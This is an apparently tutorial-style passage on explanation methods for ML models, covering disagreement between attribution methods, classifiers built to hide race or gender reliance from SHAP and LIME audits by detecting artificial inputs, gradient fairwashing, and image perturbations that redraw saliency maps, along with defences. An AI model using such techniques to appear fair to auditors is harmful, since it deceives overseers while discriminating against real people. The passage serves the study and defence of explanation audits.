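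The team also showed users pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Users chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of disagreements, but in 86% of answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a familiar method, or said they had no way to decide. The study used models that were small by present standards and did not test LRP, so the exact figures may not hold for current language models.

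*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanations from different methods agree. This removes the disagreement, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

### Hiding bias from SHAP

Interventional Shapley values depend on inputs that mix one person's features with another's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this. Each classifier first predicts whether an input is real, then bases its output on race or gender alone if it is and on a harmless feature if the input is artificial.

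Suppose a classifier's first feature is race and its second is harmless, and the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0) are both real data points. The classifier returns the race feature for real data, but it detects that the mixtures (1, 0) and (0, 1) are artificial and returns the harmless feature for them. Its output is then 0 with no features present, 0 with race alone, 1 with the harmless feature alone and 1 with both. Race gets a Shapley value of 0 and the harmless feature gets 1, although race decides the output for all real data.

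In the experiments, a random forest learned to tell real inputs from artificial ones. With one harmless feature, the attack displaced the sensitive feature from the top of SHAP's ranking in 84% of cases on COMPAS, 85% on German credit data and 100% on data about crime in US communities. With two harmless features, it did so in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. Slack and colleagues attribute the lower rates to completeness, which forces SHAP to spread the total attribution over several features.

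LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The disguised classifier could fool LIME and still match the biased one on all real inputs. When it was built to fool SHAP, it matched on only 75 to 91% of them, so the attacker lost some of the intended predictions.

Changing the background data is a poor defence. The attack worked equally well when the auditor used 5 or 15 typical examples instead of the 10 that the attacker expected, and better with a background of zeros. Conditional Shapley values avoid artificial inputs but have other drawbacks. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at a defence. An auditor could also reveal the bias without attribution scores by comparing the classifier's decisions across groups, because the disguised classifier still makes discriminatory decisions about real people.

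A dishonest developer can also manipulate gradient explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can keep a model's outputs on realistic data unchanged while choosing its gradients in directions that lead away from that data. The models x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ from the copied-feature example agree on all real inputs, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (2, −1).

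### Redrawing a map with a small change to the image

The second attack leaves the model alone and changes the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, picked a target map h*, such as the explanation of a different photograph, and searched for an altered image x̂ that minimises

‖h(x̂) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x̂) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The search follows the slope of the explanation, which involves second derivatives, so they replaced each ReLU with softplus during the search and tested the result on the original network.

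In one test on VGG-16, researchers altered 100 photographs per explanation method to make their explanation maps resemble chosen target maps. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals and kept their classification, but their maps closely resembled the targets. The attack worked on the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP with the z-plus rule, among others.

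Small changes to an input can manipulate a gradient explanation because the gradient can change direction sharply while the output stays the same. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has the same output at (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), but its gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that in a softplus network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most β·C·s between two inputs with equal output, where β is the sharpness of the softplus, C depends on the weights, and s is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along which the output stays constant. That path can be long even if the inputs are close together.

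The bound suggests computing the explanation with a small β as a defence. Writing the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 gives a gradient of about (0.5, 0.5) at both points. In the experiments, values of β around 1 largely restored the original maps, including those from LRP. SmoothGrad protected about as well but needs 10 to 50 passes, while softplus needs one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation, though with less success.

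In the 2026 comparison on ViT-B/16, the plain gradient was again the least stable method, and LRP-gamma was the most stable of the established methods in the table. KernelSHAP was less stable than SmoothGrad, perhaps partly because it draws random coalitions. The comparison used small, untargeted changes, so it doesn't show how well these methods would withstand a deliberate attack.
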